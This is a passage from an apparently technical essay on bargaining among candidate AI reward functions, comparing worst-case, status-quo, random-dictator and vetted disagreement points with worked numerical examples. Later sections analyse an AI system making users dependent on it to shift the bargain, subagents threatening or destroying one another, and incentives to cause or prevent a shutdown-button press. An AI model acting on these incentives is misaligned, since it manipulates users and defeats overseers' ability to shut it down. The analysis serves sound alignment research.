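Suppose the designer adds a policy that scores (0, -1000). Idle dominates it, so no sensible rule would select it, but it lowers R2's disagreement value to -1,000. Replacing Modest with Extreme now reduces R2's gain by only 11 per cent while multiplying R1's gain by 100, so the bargain selects Extreme with certainty. Any added policy with an R2 score below about -211 has the same effect, provided it doesn't lower R1's disagreement value.

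If the designer instead adds a bad policy that scores (-10,000, -100), the effect is the opposite. Replacing Modest with Extreme now increases R1's gain by only 10 per cent and eliminates R2's gain, so the bargain selects Modest with certainty.

| Policies added | Disagreement point | Chance of Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, -100) | 49.5% |
| (0, -1000) | (0, -1000) | 100% |
| (-10,000, -100) | (-10,000, -100) | 0% |
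| Both | (-10,000, -1000) | 0% |

Nash's condition of contraction independence doesn't rule this out, because it applies only while d stays fixed. Removing a policy here can move d.

The result can therefore depend on how thoroughly the designer lists bad policies, even if nobody inserts them deliberately. Listing every harmful policy doesn't solve this, because very low disagreement values make the bargain close to a weighted sum.

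An example from an online discussion shows how moving the disagreement point from an ordinary default to the worst outcome can reverse a choice. Two worldviews have equal weight. One counts suffering everywhere, while the other gives weight mainly to what happens locally. Measured from the default, option A gives them gains of 2 and 10, and option B gives them 4 and 6. B wins because the product of its gains is 24, compared with 20 for A.

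The worst outcome is 10,000 points below the default for the first worldview but only 2 points below it for the second. Measured from there, the gains are 10,002 and 12 for A, and 10,004 and 8 for B. A now wins, with a product of about 120,000 to B's 80,000. The first worldview prefers B by two points whether gains are measured from the default or the worst outcome, but two points barely change a gain of 10,000, so the worldview with the most to lose from the worst outcome has less influence over the choice.

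### The grant-making example and its repair

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the dependence on dominated options with a grant-maker called Abdullah. He divides his credence between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He receives four applications.

| Application | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
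| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | -50 | 0 |

Without the migraine application, the worst-case point is (10, 0). If the credences are equal, Abdullah should fund disease eradication, which gives gains of 5 and 9. The product of the gains is zero for each of the other two options, and no lottery has a higher product than disease eradication.

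Once the migraine application arrives, the disagreement point becomes (-50, 0). Cash transfers then have a product of 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for disease eradication, and again no lottery has a higher product. Abdullah switches to cash transfers because someone proposed harming rats. The switch also goes against the theory that gives moral weight to rats, which ranks disease eradication higher.

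Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it compelling that adding or removing dominated options should not change the choice. This requirement is weaker than contraction independence, which also covers options on the frontier. They point out that using the frontier minimum satisfies the weaker requirement. The migraine research is not on the frontier, so the disagreement point stays at (10, 0) and Abdullah still funds disease eradication. A similar change lets the rival method, which rescales each theory to the same spread, satisfy the requirement too, so they don't count this as an advantage for bargaining.

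The repair does not address the Goodhart effect. With the frontier minimum as the disagreement point, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Proposition 1 implies that the chance of Extreme equals the credence in R1. That chance is 50 per cent here, even if Extreme scores -10,000 under R2.

A policy that nobody would choose can still move the frontier minimum if it is even slightly better for one candidate. Suppose the added policy scores (1001, -1000) instead of (0, -1000). It produces one more smile than Extreme and does ten times as much damage to wellbeing. No other policy produces as many smiles, so the added policy is on the frontier and lowers R2's disagreement value to -1,000. The bargain then selects Extreme with certainty.

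The repair also becomes less effective as the list of candidates grows. A policy that is the single best option for at least one candidate is on the frontier, whatever that candidate's credence. If Abdullah had a one-in-a-million credence in a theory that valued only knowledge about migraines, the rat experiments would join the frontier, and the all-species theory's disagreement value would fall back to -50.

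### Finding the frontier minimum

In engineering problems with several objectives, the frontier minimum is known as the nadir point. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, describe it as a standard disagreement point for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. (They minimise costs, so the worst value in their version is the highest.)

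The nadir is hard to locate because the search has to explore policies that do well on a few objectives and badly on others. The difficulty grows with the number of objectives. Binois and colleagues note that these extreme parts of the frontier are of little interest to someone looking for a single balanced solution.

They describe a cheaper substitute called the pseudo-nadir. For candidate reward functions, the designer would calculate it in three steps:

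1. Find each candidate's favourite policy.
2. Score all of these favourites under every candidate.
3. Take each candidate's lowest score in the resulting table.

With two candidates that each have a single favourite, this gives the true nadir. In the worked example, the favourites are Extreme and Modest, and the lowest scores are 10 and -100.

With three or more candidates, the pseudo-nadir can be too high or too low. Suppose three candidates' best policies score (10, 5, 5), (5, 10, 5) and (5, 5, 10), so the pseudo-nadir is (5, 5, 5). If another policy scores (9, 9, 0), it is also on the frontier, and the true nadir is (5, 5, 0). Using the pseudo-nadir would then give the third candidate a veto over that policy, although the worst-case point was meant to remove vetoes.

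The estimate can instead be too low when a candidate reward function has two optimal policies. If the search returns one that is much worse under another candidate, the table will include a dominated policy, which lowers the disagreement point.

Binois and colleagues also allow a decision-maker to replace some of the nadir's values with limits of acceptance. They apply this to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but it works with the Nash product too. In the worked example, setting R2's limit at 0 changes d from (10, -100) to (10, 0) and reduces the chance of Extreme to 4.5 per cent. The designer has deliberately given R2 a veto and must justify the limit.

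### Learning the minimum from human feedback

When the candidates are learned from data, their lowest scores are especially hard to estimate. Zhong and colleagues provide direct evidence of this, although their reward functions represent different people rather than competing interpretations of one goal. Their method fits a reward function to each person's choices between pairs of actions. In each situation, it shifts each reward function so that the worst available action scores zero. It then chooses the policy with the highest average Nash product under the most pessimistic reward estimates consistent with the data.

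Zhong and colleagues chose the minimum partly because it is easy to compute once a reward function is known. Learning it accurately from comparisons is harder. Their limit on how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one has the form

$$\text{shortfall}\;\lesssim\;M\,C^{*}\,\varepsilon$$

Here M is the number of people and ε reflects the error in the fitted rewards, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per person. C* measures how poorly the data cover the policies that matter, which include each person's best and worst policies under both the true and the estimated rewards. If nobody compared very bad actions, C* can be large even when the data cover good behaviour well.

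A method that maximises a plain sum of rewards needs no zero, and its C* depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. With the same zero, the egalitarian rule has the same extra requirement as the Nash product. Zhong and colleagues prove that, in the hardest cases, no method can avoid a shortfall that grows in proportion to the limit on C*. Doubling that limit therefore requires about four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

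Taking a minimum also turns random errors into a consistent bias. Suppose 1,000 policies each have a true score of -100 under R2, and a learned version of R2 scores them with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 50. The lowest estimate will typically be about -260. In the worked example, using that estimate as R2's disagreement value makes the bargain select Extreme with certainty, even if the learned scores for Modest and Extreme are correct.

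Computing the pseudo-nadir doesn't require searching for the lowest estimate. But it still depends on R2's score for R1's favourite policy, Extreme, which is unlikely to resemble anything in R2's training data.

Zhong and colleagues mention that the reward of a reference policy could serve as the zero instead. This would usually be easier to estimate, since developers can collect as many comparisons involving that policy as they need. If the reference were the policy in use, the disagreement point would be the status quo rather than the worst case.

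### Starting from everyone dying

A designer could choose one fixed catastrophe as the disagreement point, so that adding policies to the list would not change it. Vanessa Kosoy has proposed this for an AI system that bargains among its users' values, with everyone dying as the disagreement point. She considers this a natural choice, assuming that humanity will otherwise build an AI system that kills everyone. The bargain then guarantees every user an outcome no worse than death.

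That guarantee may not be worth much to someone millions of people want to harm. Under the Nash product, such a person could receive an outcome only slightly better than death. Kosoy thinks the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would protect people better, because it comes close to maximising the smallest gain among users.

She also suggests holding two bargains. In the first, the system scores each outcome for a user as if everyone else's experiences were already ideal by that user's standards. This removes the influence of wishes about how other people should live. The disagreement point for this bargain is everyone dying. The system then scores the result using each user's original values, and those scores become the disagreement point for a second bargain, which also uses the original values.

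Not every user considers everyone dying the worst possible outcome, so vetoes are still possible. Someone who would accept extinction to end all suffering could reject almost any future. Kosoy allows that the system may need to exclude some outliers, but another participant in the discussion saw no principled way to decide which ones.

Applying the proposal to candidate reward functions is an inference, and the worked example gives little reason for optimism. If extinction scores 0 under R1 and -1,000 under R2, the disagreement point is (0, -1000), and the bargain selects Extreme with certainty. Kosoy's first bargain has no obvious counterpart here, because reward functions have no experiences of their own. Repeating the bargain with unchanged candidates wouldn't help, because the first result is already on the Pareto frontier.

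### Using the worst acceptable policy

A more promising approach is to take the minimum over a small set of policies that people would tolerate, and then bargain over the full list. Policies outside that set can't lower the disagreement values. In the worked example, the minimum over Idle, Current and Modest is (0, 0), so the chance of Extreme returns to 4 per cent and falls as the disaster becomes more severe. Taking the minimum over Current and Modest alone gives (6, 9), the same as the status-quo point.

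Each candidate again has a veto, but a weaker one than under the inaction point. With Idle, Current and Modest in the set, R3's disagreement value is -2, its value for Current. R3's veto therefore rules out policies that use more energy than Current, but not Modest.

The designer still has to decide which policies are tolerable, and mistakenly adding a bad one to the set moves the disagreement point just as before. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a similar concern about rescaling moral theories over a broad set of possible options, and they too would like dominated options to make no difference. People should therefore review each policy that sets one of the minimum values, since removing any other policy leaves d unchanged.

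## Using a random dictator as the disagreement point

If the disagreement point is the minimum over policies that people would tolerate, someone has to decide which policies are tolerable. The random-dictator point avoids that decision. It is the expected result of drawing a candidate reward function at random and following the policy that scores highest under it. The designer can calculate it from just the listed policies, the candidate reward functions and their credences.

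### Calculating the point

1. Find each candidate's favourite policy.
2. Score all of these favourites under every candidate.
3. Average each candidate's scores, weighting each favourite by the credence in the candidate that prefers it.

The first two steps are the same as for the pseudo-nadir.

In the worked example, R1's favourite is Extreme and R2's is Modest. With equal credences,

$$d=\tfrac12(1000,-100)+\tfrac12(10,10)=(505,-45)$$

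The lottery that follows Extreme half the time and Modest otherwise also has these scores. It is on the Pareto frontier, so no policy improves on it for both candidates. The lottery is the only eligible policy, so the system follows it, just as it keeps a status quo that no policy improves on.

The chance of Extreme therefore equals the credence in R1, however bad Extreme is under R2. If Extreme scored -10,000 under R2, R2's disagreement value would fall to -4,995, but the chance of Extreme would still be 50 per cent.

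If the designer bans lotteries, the bargain has no solution, because every option leaves at least one reward function below its disagreement value. Modest gives R1 a score of 10, below its disagreement value of 505, and Idle and Current give R1 even less. Extreme gives R2 -100, below its disagreement value of -45.

### Influence in proportion to credence

The main attraction of this disagreement point is that an improbable candidate has a small influence on the outcome instead of a veto. If the bargain includes R3, the energy-saving candidate, with its credence of 1 per cent, the result is a lottery that selects Idle 1 per cent of the time and Extreme and Modest 49.5 per cent of the time each.

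The random-dictator point can also move the system away from a harmful status quo. When Extreme is the status quo and the credence in R2 is 99 per cent, this point cuts the chance of Extreme to 1 per cent, whereas the status-quo point left Extreme in place. Adding dominated policies doesn't affect the result, provided they are not tied for some candidate's favourite. The policy that scored (0, -1000) made Extreme certain under the worst-case point, but it has no effect here.

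Kaczmarek and colleagues make a philosophical case for proportional influence. They imagine Jane, who wants to give away her fortune but is torn between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory, whereas maximising expected value would usually send everything to one cause. They also point out that some philanthropists appear to distribute billions of dollars proportionally.

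They also raise two objections to proportional division as a complete rule. It gives no guidance when the options can't be divided, and it can lead to reckless choices. In one case, a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. One theory values the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Dividing the available bricks between the two shafts would kill every animal, which both theories consider the worst result.

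They therefore use proportional shares only as the disagreement point. They justify this by comparison with markets, where people own things before they trade and accept only deals that leave them better off than using their own property.

For choices that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving each theory a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to its credence. The winner decides what to do, subject to any deal made before the draw. With no deal, this is the random-dictator point. In the mineshaft case, the lottery has expected scores of 15 and 7.5. Leaving both shafts open scores 16 and 8, so the theories agree to that. (The stated survivors, six giraffes and twelve canaries, would actually score 18 and 9, which doesn't change the choice.)

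The lottery is harder to accept when no such deal exists. Suppose someone has 10 per cent credence in a theory that recommends pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90 per cent credence in one that forbids it. The lottery then gives a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of the paper's three authors finds this result plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

They therefore offer a second version, in which the person takes whichever action the lottery is most likely to select. This version avoids pushing the man, but it wouldn't protect a designer from Extreme. If the designer had 51 per cent credence in R1, the rule would be certain to select Extreme, because it would follow only the most probable candidate.

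The market analogy is also weak for reward functions, since a mistaken candidate owns no share of the system's behaviour. Proportional influence makes more sense as a way to spread risk over many small decisions. In *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024) recommend considering chance-based voting methods only when a group decides often and the decisions are not momentous. Armstrong's robot can safely choose left or right at random, but running Extreme even once may cause harm.

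### When a compromise beats the lottery

With a random dictator as the disagreement point, the default is a lottery that includes every candidate's most extreme policy. Bargaining can improve on this lottery only if some policy, or mixture of policies, is better for every candidate.

Research on voting uses the same condition. In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) propose that each voter submit two ballots, one naming a consensus option and one naming a favourite. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, the option on a randomly drawn favourite ballot wins. They call an option a potential consensus if everyone likes it at least as much as the random draw and someone likes it more.

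In their example, six of ten voters favour option A, which is the status quo, and four favour B. Everyone considers C almost as good as their favourite. If the group keeps A whenever it fails to agree, the six have a reason to block C. If a random ballot decides instead, blocking C leads to a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of B, so all ten have a reason to accept C.

The argument about incentives doesn't apply to reward functions, because they don't vote strategically, but the choice of disagreement point still affects which options are eligible. If A is the status-quo point, step 5 rules out C because six voters prefer A, whereas C is eligible under the random-dictator point.

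A similar compromise can fix the worked example. Suppose engineers find a fifth policy, Shared, that scores (700, 9). It is not optimal under either candidate, so d stays at (505, -45).

| Policy | R1's gain over d | R2's gain over d |
|---|---|---|
| Even lottery between Extreme and Modest | 0 | 0 |
| Shared | 195 | 54 |

The product of the gains for Shared is 195 × 54 = 10,530. Mixing in a 1 per cent chance of Extreme changes the gains to 198 and 52.91, which lowers the product to about 10,476. Mixing in Modest also lowers it, because R1 loses 690 points for every point R2 gains. The bargain therefore selects Shared with certainty, and the chance of Extreme falls from 50 per cent to zero.

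A compromise is eligible on its own only if it produces more than half of Extreme's smiles. If Shared scored (400, 9), the bargain would mix it with Extreme, giving Extreme a probability of about 34 per cent. With inaction as the disagreement point, the same policy would win outright.

An improbable candidate can still veto a compromise. Suppose a third candidate has a credence of 1 per cent and scores Modest 1, Shared -1 and everything else 0, while R1 and R2 share the remaining credence equally. The new candidate's disagreement value is 0.505, so Shared is ineligible, even though it scores 700 under R1 and 9 under R2. No mixture containing Shared gives all three candidates at least their disagreement values either. The bargain therefore returns to the lottery, which has a 49.5 per cent chance of choosing the disastrous Extreme. Under the inaction point, a veto would leave the system idle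 instead.

Simulations of voting suggest that compromises acceptable to everyone may be hard to reach in practice. In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) compared ten voting methods on more than 2.5 million artificial decisions. They measured satisfaction from zero for a voter's least-preferred option to 100 per cent for the favourite. Average satisfaction was about 57 per cent both for a plain random ballot and for the two-ballot method from 2010, so asking for unanimous consensus first made little difference.

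A method that maximises the Nash product of voters' ratings, measured from a rating of zero, reached 61 per cent. It still used about 80 per cent as much randomness as the random ballot. The simulated voters sometimes voted strategically, so the figures are only indirect evidence about candidate reward functions.

### Midpoint domination

Economists also use a random dictator to test bargaining rules. One such test, midpoint domination, requires a rule to give each of n equal parties at least the payoff it would expect if every party had a 1/n chance of being dictator. Rachmilevitch (2014) notes in *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution* that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both meet this requirement.

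The condition is strong enough to single out Nash's formula when combined with one other. De Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, reports a 1983 result by the economist Hervé Moulin: the Nash solution is the only rule with a single answer that meets both midpoint domination and contraction independence. De Clippel proves a similar result with a different second condition, which says that moving d part of the way towards the chosen outcome should not change the choice. (With more than two parties, his proof requires a smooth frontier.)

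These results take d as given and use the random-dictator lottery only to check the outcome, so they don't show that d should be the random-dictator point. In de Clippel's version, a dictator can choose only among outcomes that leave every other party at or above d. A designer who sets d at inaction or the status quo therefore already gets much of this guarantee, without building Extreme into the default.

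The guarantee doesn't fully hold in the worked example. With d = (0, 0), R1 as dictator could choose at most a 1 in 11 chance of Extreme, and that lottery scores (100, 0). R2 would choose Modest, so a random dictator averages (55, 5). The Nash solution gives (50, 5.6), which is 5 fewer smiles for R1 than the random dictator gives.

De Clippel's proof excludes cases like this by assuming that a party can always gain when another gives up some of its surplus over d. Here, R2 gains nothing when R1's score falls below 10. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2019), in *The midpoint-constrained egalitarian bargaining solution*, use a weaker standard that guarantees each party only 1/n of its ideal payoff. The Nash solution meets this standard whenever lotteries are allowed, but Karos and Rachmilevitch note that the egalitarian solution can fail it.

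Midpoint domination doesn't always lead to Nash's formula. *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) combines it with four other standard conditions and derives a rule that gives each party 1/n of its ideal payoff and divides the remainder equally. Equal division requires a common unit, which smiles and wellbeing lack, so this rule is little help in choosing between them.

### Ties, small errors and powerful searches

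Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the random-dictator point is undefined when a theory has two or more options tied for best and another theory scores those options differently. This could happen often with reward functions, since a candidate that measures only one thing gives the same score to options that differ only in other ways.

If two policies tie for best under a reward function, the software's arbitrary choice between them can determine whether the bargain selects a safe policy or a gamble. Suppose the original list also contains a policy that scores (-2000, 10), tying with Modest under R2. If the search returns this policy as the maximiser of R2, d becomes (-500, -45) and the bargain selects Modest with certainty. If it returns Modest, Extreme gets a 50 per cent chance.

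*Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) studies two people who will toss a coin for the role of dictator if they can't agree. If several options are equally good for the dictator, the dictator must choose the one that is best for the other person. This rule settles the tie by selecting Modest as R2's favourite. With three or more candidates, it can fail to settle a tie because one tied policy may be better for the second candidate and another better for the third.

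Small errors can also change the outcome when a reward function scores two options almost equally. In the Shared example, R2 scores Shared at 9 and Modest at 10. If an error raised R2's score for Shared to 10.5, Shared would become R2's favourite, and R1's disagreement value would rise from 505 to 850. R1 scores Shared at only 700, so Shared would no longer be eligible on its own. The bargain would instead return an even lottery between Shared and Extreme, so raising R2's score for the compromise would increase the chance of Extreme from zero to 50 per cent.

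Finding the policy that maximises each suspect reward function also means optimising that function without restraint. The system can do this in simulation without following the resulting policies, but their scores still determine the disagreement point d, and learned rewards are least reliable on such policies.

A more powerful search can make the bargain worse. If it found a policy scoring (1,000,000, -100), mixing a tiny chance of that policy with Modest would beat Shared for both candidates. Shared would then no longer be on the frontier, and the bargain would give the new policy a 50 per cent chance.

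### Restricting what the dictators can choose

De Clippel's restriction is one way to exclude extreme favourites, but it requires an existing disagreement point and may add little to it. In the worked example, with inaction as the initial disagreement point, the restricted dictators' average is (55, 5), which is already on the frontier. Using this average as the new d raises the chance of Extreme only from 4.0 to 4.5 per cent.

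Soileau instead repeatedly discards every outcome that is worse than the coin toss for either person and lets the dictators choose again from what remains, until only one outcome is left. In the original example, this stops immediately at the 50 per cent lottery. With Shared at (700, 9), the procedure gives Extreme a chance of about 10 per cent, whereas a single Nash bargain from the first lottery selects Shared with certainty.

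Vetoes are another way to restrict the dictators' choices. *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining* (2021) analyses procedures that combine rounds of vetoes with random dictators to guarantee voters a minimum result. A designer could similarly let each candidate veto its worst policy before the dictators choose. R1 would veto Idle and R2 would veto Extreme, after which both would favour Modest. But if the list contained two versions of Extreme, R2 could remove only one. A candidate with a credence of one in a million would also get a full veto, so influence would no longer be proportional to credence.

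The most direct fix is for people to vet a set of policies and let the dictators choose only from that set, while the bargain still covers the full list. If the vetted set contains Idle, Current and Modest, both candidates favour Modest, so d = (10, 10). The bargain then selects Modest with certainty for any credences above zero. Taking the minimum over the same set gave d = (0, 0) and a 4 per cent chance of Extreme.

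This repair also gives R3 its small share of influence without stopping the system. Idle scores highest under R3, so d becomes (9.9, 9.9, -0.99), and the bargain follows Modest 99 per cent of the time and Idle 1 per cent.

A high disagreement point can also exclude good new policies. If Shared is on the full list but nobody has vetted it, it is excluded because its R2 score of 9 is below the disagreement value of 10. The bargain then keeps Modest, giving up 690 smiles to protect one point of wellbeing. Shared would win with certainty if the disagreement point were the minimum over the vetted set.

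Vetting also has to be reliable in the cases where people are most likely to be fooled. A bad policy that passes vetting changes d only if some candidate ranks it highest, but mistaken candidates are likely to do that. If reviewers approved Extreme because its smiles looked genuine, the disagreement point would return to (505, -45).

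## Protecting the disagreement point from manipulation

Candidate reward functions only score policies, so they can't manipulate the bargain themselves. But the bargain also depends on credences, a list of policies and a disagreement point d, and people or the AI system can tamper with all of these. The AI system can shift d by changing what would happen without it. People who label data or propose candidates can distort scores and credences. The process that generates the policies, which may be the system itself, can add bad ones or leave out good ones.

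### A system that people can't do without

Suppose the designer uses the inaction point and recalculates it every month. At first Idle scores (0, 0), and the bargain gives Extreme a 4 per cent chance. During the month, the system takes over so much of its users' planning and company that they cope badly without it. Idle now scores (0, -50), while the scores of the other policies stay the same. With equal credences, the chance of Extreme becomes

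$$q=\frac{\tfrac12(10+50)}{110}-\frac{\tfrac12(10-0)}{990}=\frac{53}{198}$$

This is about 27 per cent. R1's expected score rises from 50 to 275, and R2's falls from 5.6 to -19.4. A month earlier, R2's veto would have excluded this lottery.

The system has an incentive to lower d even if it doesn't favour smiles. It aims to maximise the Nash product, which measures gains from d, so it can increase the product by lowering d as well as by raising a score. Here the largest available product rises from 16.7 to 91.7. Even if the system followed Modest throughout, the product would rise from 10 to 24.5 without any improvement in people's lives.

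The system may even accept real losses to lower d. If an action lowers a candidate's score by c points under every policy and its disagreement value by k points, the candidate's measured gain changes by k − c. Suppose that making users dependent lowers R2's score by 20 points for Modest and Extreme and by 50 for Idle. The largest product is still 61.7, well above the original 16.7, although R2's expected score is now -29.4.

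The system has this incentive if it plans beyond the next recalculation of d, or if training rewards it for the products it achieves afterwards. A system that considers only the current month's bargain has no such incentive, though it could still make people dependent by accident. With d fixed at (0, 0), making people dependent at a loss of 20 points would lower the product, so the system would avoid it.

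Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, found the same behaviour in systems that learn their reward while acting on it. They call a learning process riggable if the system's actions can change which reward it should expect to learn. In their example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The mother will say banker, which is worth 10 points, and the father will say doctor, which is worth 1. If asking the mother takes a point off the child's score under both reward functions, the child still asks her and ends up with 9. Applying this to d is an inference, but in both cases the system accepts a loss under every candidate to change the standard it will be judged by.

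Using existing AI products can make it harder to go without them, although these products don't bargain. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that even brief use of an AI helper made people less persistent and worse at working alone. In an experiment described in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), after a month of daily personal conversations with an AI, people's preference for talking to humans had fallen by 10.3 per cent and their preference for AI had risen by 11.6 per cent.

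Some products also encourage the attachment. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described AI companions that told them they were needed and pushed them to keep talking. In the most severe cases reported in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, people consulted an AI before almost every action and were distressed at the prospect of losing access.

This can affect a developer's decisions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) recounts the backlash, including from users attached to the model's personality, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI then restored access for paying users. None of these studies measures how far wellbeing falls when an AI system is switched off, so they don't show whether a drop of 50 points is realistic.

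### Threats in bargaining theory

Bargainers can also deliberately worsen the disagreement point. Nash extended his theory to parties who can threaten each other in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Each party first chooses what it will do if the talks fail. Those choices determine the disagreement point, and the parties then receive the Nash solution measured from it. A party may therefore choose an action it would hate to carry out, because the threat improves its deal.

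*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) is about compromise between agents in distant parts of the universe, but one of its examples applies to any two parties. The first party chooses a row and the second chooses a column. Each cell lists the first party's payoff, then the second's.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (-4, 2) |
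| Row 2 | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (-3, 2) |

Without threats, the parties would end up at (3, 3), a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Bargaining from there gives (4, 4).

If the second party threatens to play column 3, the disagreement point becomes (-3, 2). Carrying out the threat would lower the second party's payoff by one point compared with the equilibrium, and the first party's by six. The Nash solution now gives them gains of 5.5 and 2.75 over the disagreement point, or payoffs of 2.5 and 4.75. The first party gets less than it would have with no deal and no threats.

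Nash also derived this disagreement point from axioms, one of which requires that taking options away from a party can never improve its result. Treutlein objects that using the threat point assumes parties can commit to actions they would not otherwise take, and that it lets coercion shape the agreement. He suggests that rational parties should refuse to give in to threats, so they shouldn't measure their gains from the threat point.

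### Defaults that don't reward threats

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, develops this objection using the coco (cooperative-competitive) value, which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai introduced for two parties who can pay each other. Each party receives half of the largest total they could earn together. The weaker party then pays the stronger one half the margin by which it would lose an imagined contest in which each tries only to finish as far ahead of the other as possible.

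This rewards inventing ways to hurt people. If one party gains an option that costs it nothing and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500 for not using it. (The coco value also needs a common currency, which smiles and wellbeing lack.)

Diffractor traces the problem to an axiom much like Nash's, that extra options can't make a party worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because a sensible opponent will swerve. If that driver had a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that they sometimes swerve too.

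The proposed alternative is a default in which each party chooses its best response to the other's action, without considering how the default affects the deal. In Treutlein's example, this default is (3, 3). Diffractor prefers a broader version, the correlated equilibrium, which lets the parties coordinate using a shared random signal. Computers can find a correlated equilibrium efficiently, unlike Nash equilibria in general. But there are usually many, and it is unclear which to choose or how to extend the method to more than two parties.

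Commenters on the post noted that a driver who is free to choose any policy might commit to going straight, so the threat isn't always empty. They also noted that parties could try to change their own preferences before the talks to get a better equilibrium. One commenter suggested using whatever actually happens when talks fail as the disagreement point, but nobody observes this if the talks always succeed.

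Treutlein found another problem that arises with three parties. In one example, the equilibrium gives them (5, 5, 15), and a compromise gives them (6, 6, 17). The first two can get 8 each with a separate deal, which leaves the third with 5. No agreement that gives all three at least their equilibrium payoffs is safe from such a deal. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* studies a version of the threat game in which every group of parties chooses a joint threat.

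Diffractor later proposed a rule whose payoffs don't change when parties gain buttons that only destroy each other's payoffs. Some thought experiments suggest that even this rule is not fully protected against threats.

For reward functions that only score policies, the default should be one that people would be willing to carry out even if it had no effect on the bargain. A tolerable status quo or a safe fallback policy meets this condition, but the worst outcome or a random draw that could select Extreme does not.

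### When candidates gain the power to threaten

If the designer gives each candidate a subagent, a part of the system that acts to increase that candidate's score, the subagents can make threats. Suppose R1's subagent could act alone whenever the subagents failed to agree, and one of its options reduced wellbeing by 50 points without affecting smiles. By committing to that option, it would move d from (0, 0) to (0, -50). The chance of Extreme would again rise from 4 to 27 per cent, this time without any change in the users' lives.

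John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes a system with two subagents. One pursues a task, and the other wants the system to shut down if someone presses a button. The system acts only when both agree and otherwise takes a default action. They consider inaction the obvious default, but the shutdown subagent will then veto everything unless it has an option it prefers to inaction.

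One commenter pointed out that either subagent could demand an equal share of influence and threaten to veto every action until it got one. The designer's intended bargaining weights might then have little effect. Another noted that each subagent would have a reason to destroy the other before anyone pressed the button, since this would remove the veto. A designer can avoid both problems by calculating the bargain directly from the candidates' scores, without subagents.

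### What the shutdown problem shows

*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* argues that calculating the bargain directly doesn't remove every incentive to manipulate. The post considers a system that acts once, sees whether someone has pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. The post scales the task score and the shutdown score from 0 to 1 and multiplies them, which implicitly sets the disagreement point d to (0, 0).

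If someone presses the button and the system refuses to shut down, the shutdown score is zero, so the product is zero too. The system therefore obeys. But while it can still influence whether anyone presses the button, it has a reason to cause a press if the product would be higher after one, and to prevent a press if the product would be lower. The product is the same with or without a press only by coincidence, unless the designer adjusts the scores to make it so, which causes other problems.

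Suppose the task score is 0.2 if the system shuts down and 0.8 if it continues. The shutdown score is 1 if the system obeys a press and 0.5 if nobody presses. The table below shows how the shutdown candidate's disagreement value affects the incentive when the task's disagreement value is fixed at zero.

| Shutdown disagreement value | Product after a press | Product without a press | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
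| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Prevent a press |
| 1/3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | None |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.08 | Cause a press |

Changing the disagreement value can therefore reverse the direction of the manipulation. The value of 1/3 removes the incentive only for these task scores. If continuing scored 0.9 instead of 0.8, the system would again try to prevent a press.

The post averages the product over the two outcomes, whereas the Nash solution multiplies the average gains. Switching to it doesn't help. With d at (0, 0) and a system that always obeys the button, the product of the averages is highest when the probability of a press is 1/6, so the system would try to raise a lower probability and reduce a higher one. A well-chosen disagreement point therefore can't prevent manipulation of an event that affects the candidates' gains and that the system can influence. The post leaves open whether the Kalai-Smorodinsky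 solution would do better.

Wentworth and Lorell try to remove the incentive to manipulate the button by having each subagent plan as if the button's state were already fixed. This makes the system act on false beliefs. One commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* noted that the system would bet heavily that the button's state is unrelated to whether a human presses it, and would lose money to anyone who knew better.

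### Duplicate candidates

People who propose candidates can try to gain influence by submitting the same one several times. This has no effect if the designer divides the original's credence among the copies, but it increases their influence if the designer gives every entry equal credence.

| Disagreement point | Chance of Extreme with one copy of R1 | Three copies | Nine copies |
|---|---|---|---|
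| Status quo (6, 9) | 0.25% | 0.58% | 0.78% |
| Inaction (0, 0) | 4.0% | 6.6% | 8.1% |
| Worst case (0, -100) | 49.5% | 74.7% | 89.9% |
| Random dictator | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Under the first two disagreement points, R2's veto keeps the chance of Extreme below 0.91 per cent and 9.1 per cent respectively, however many copies of R1 there are. The worst-case and random-dictator points have no such limit.

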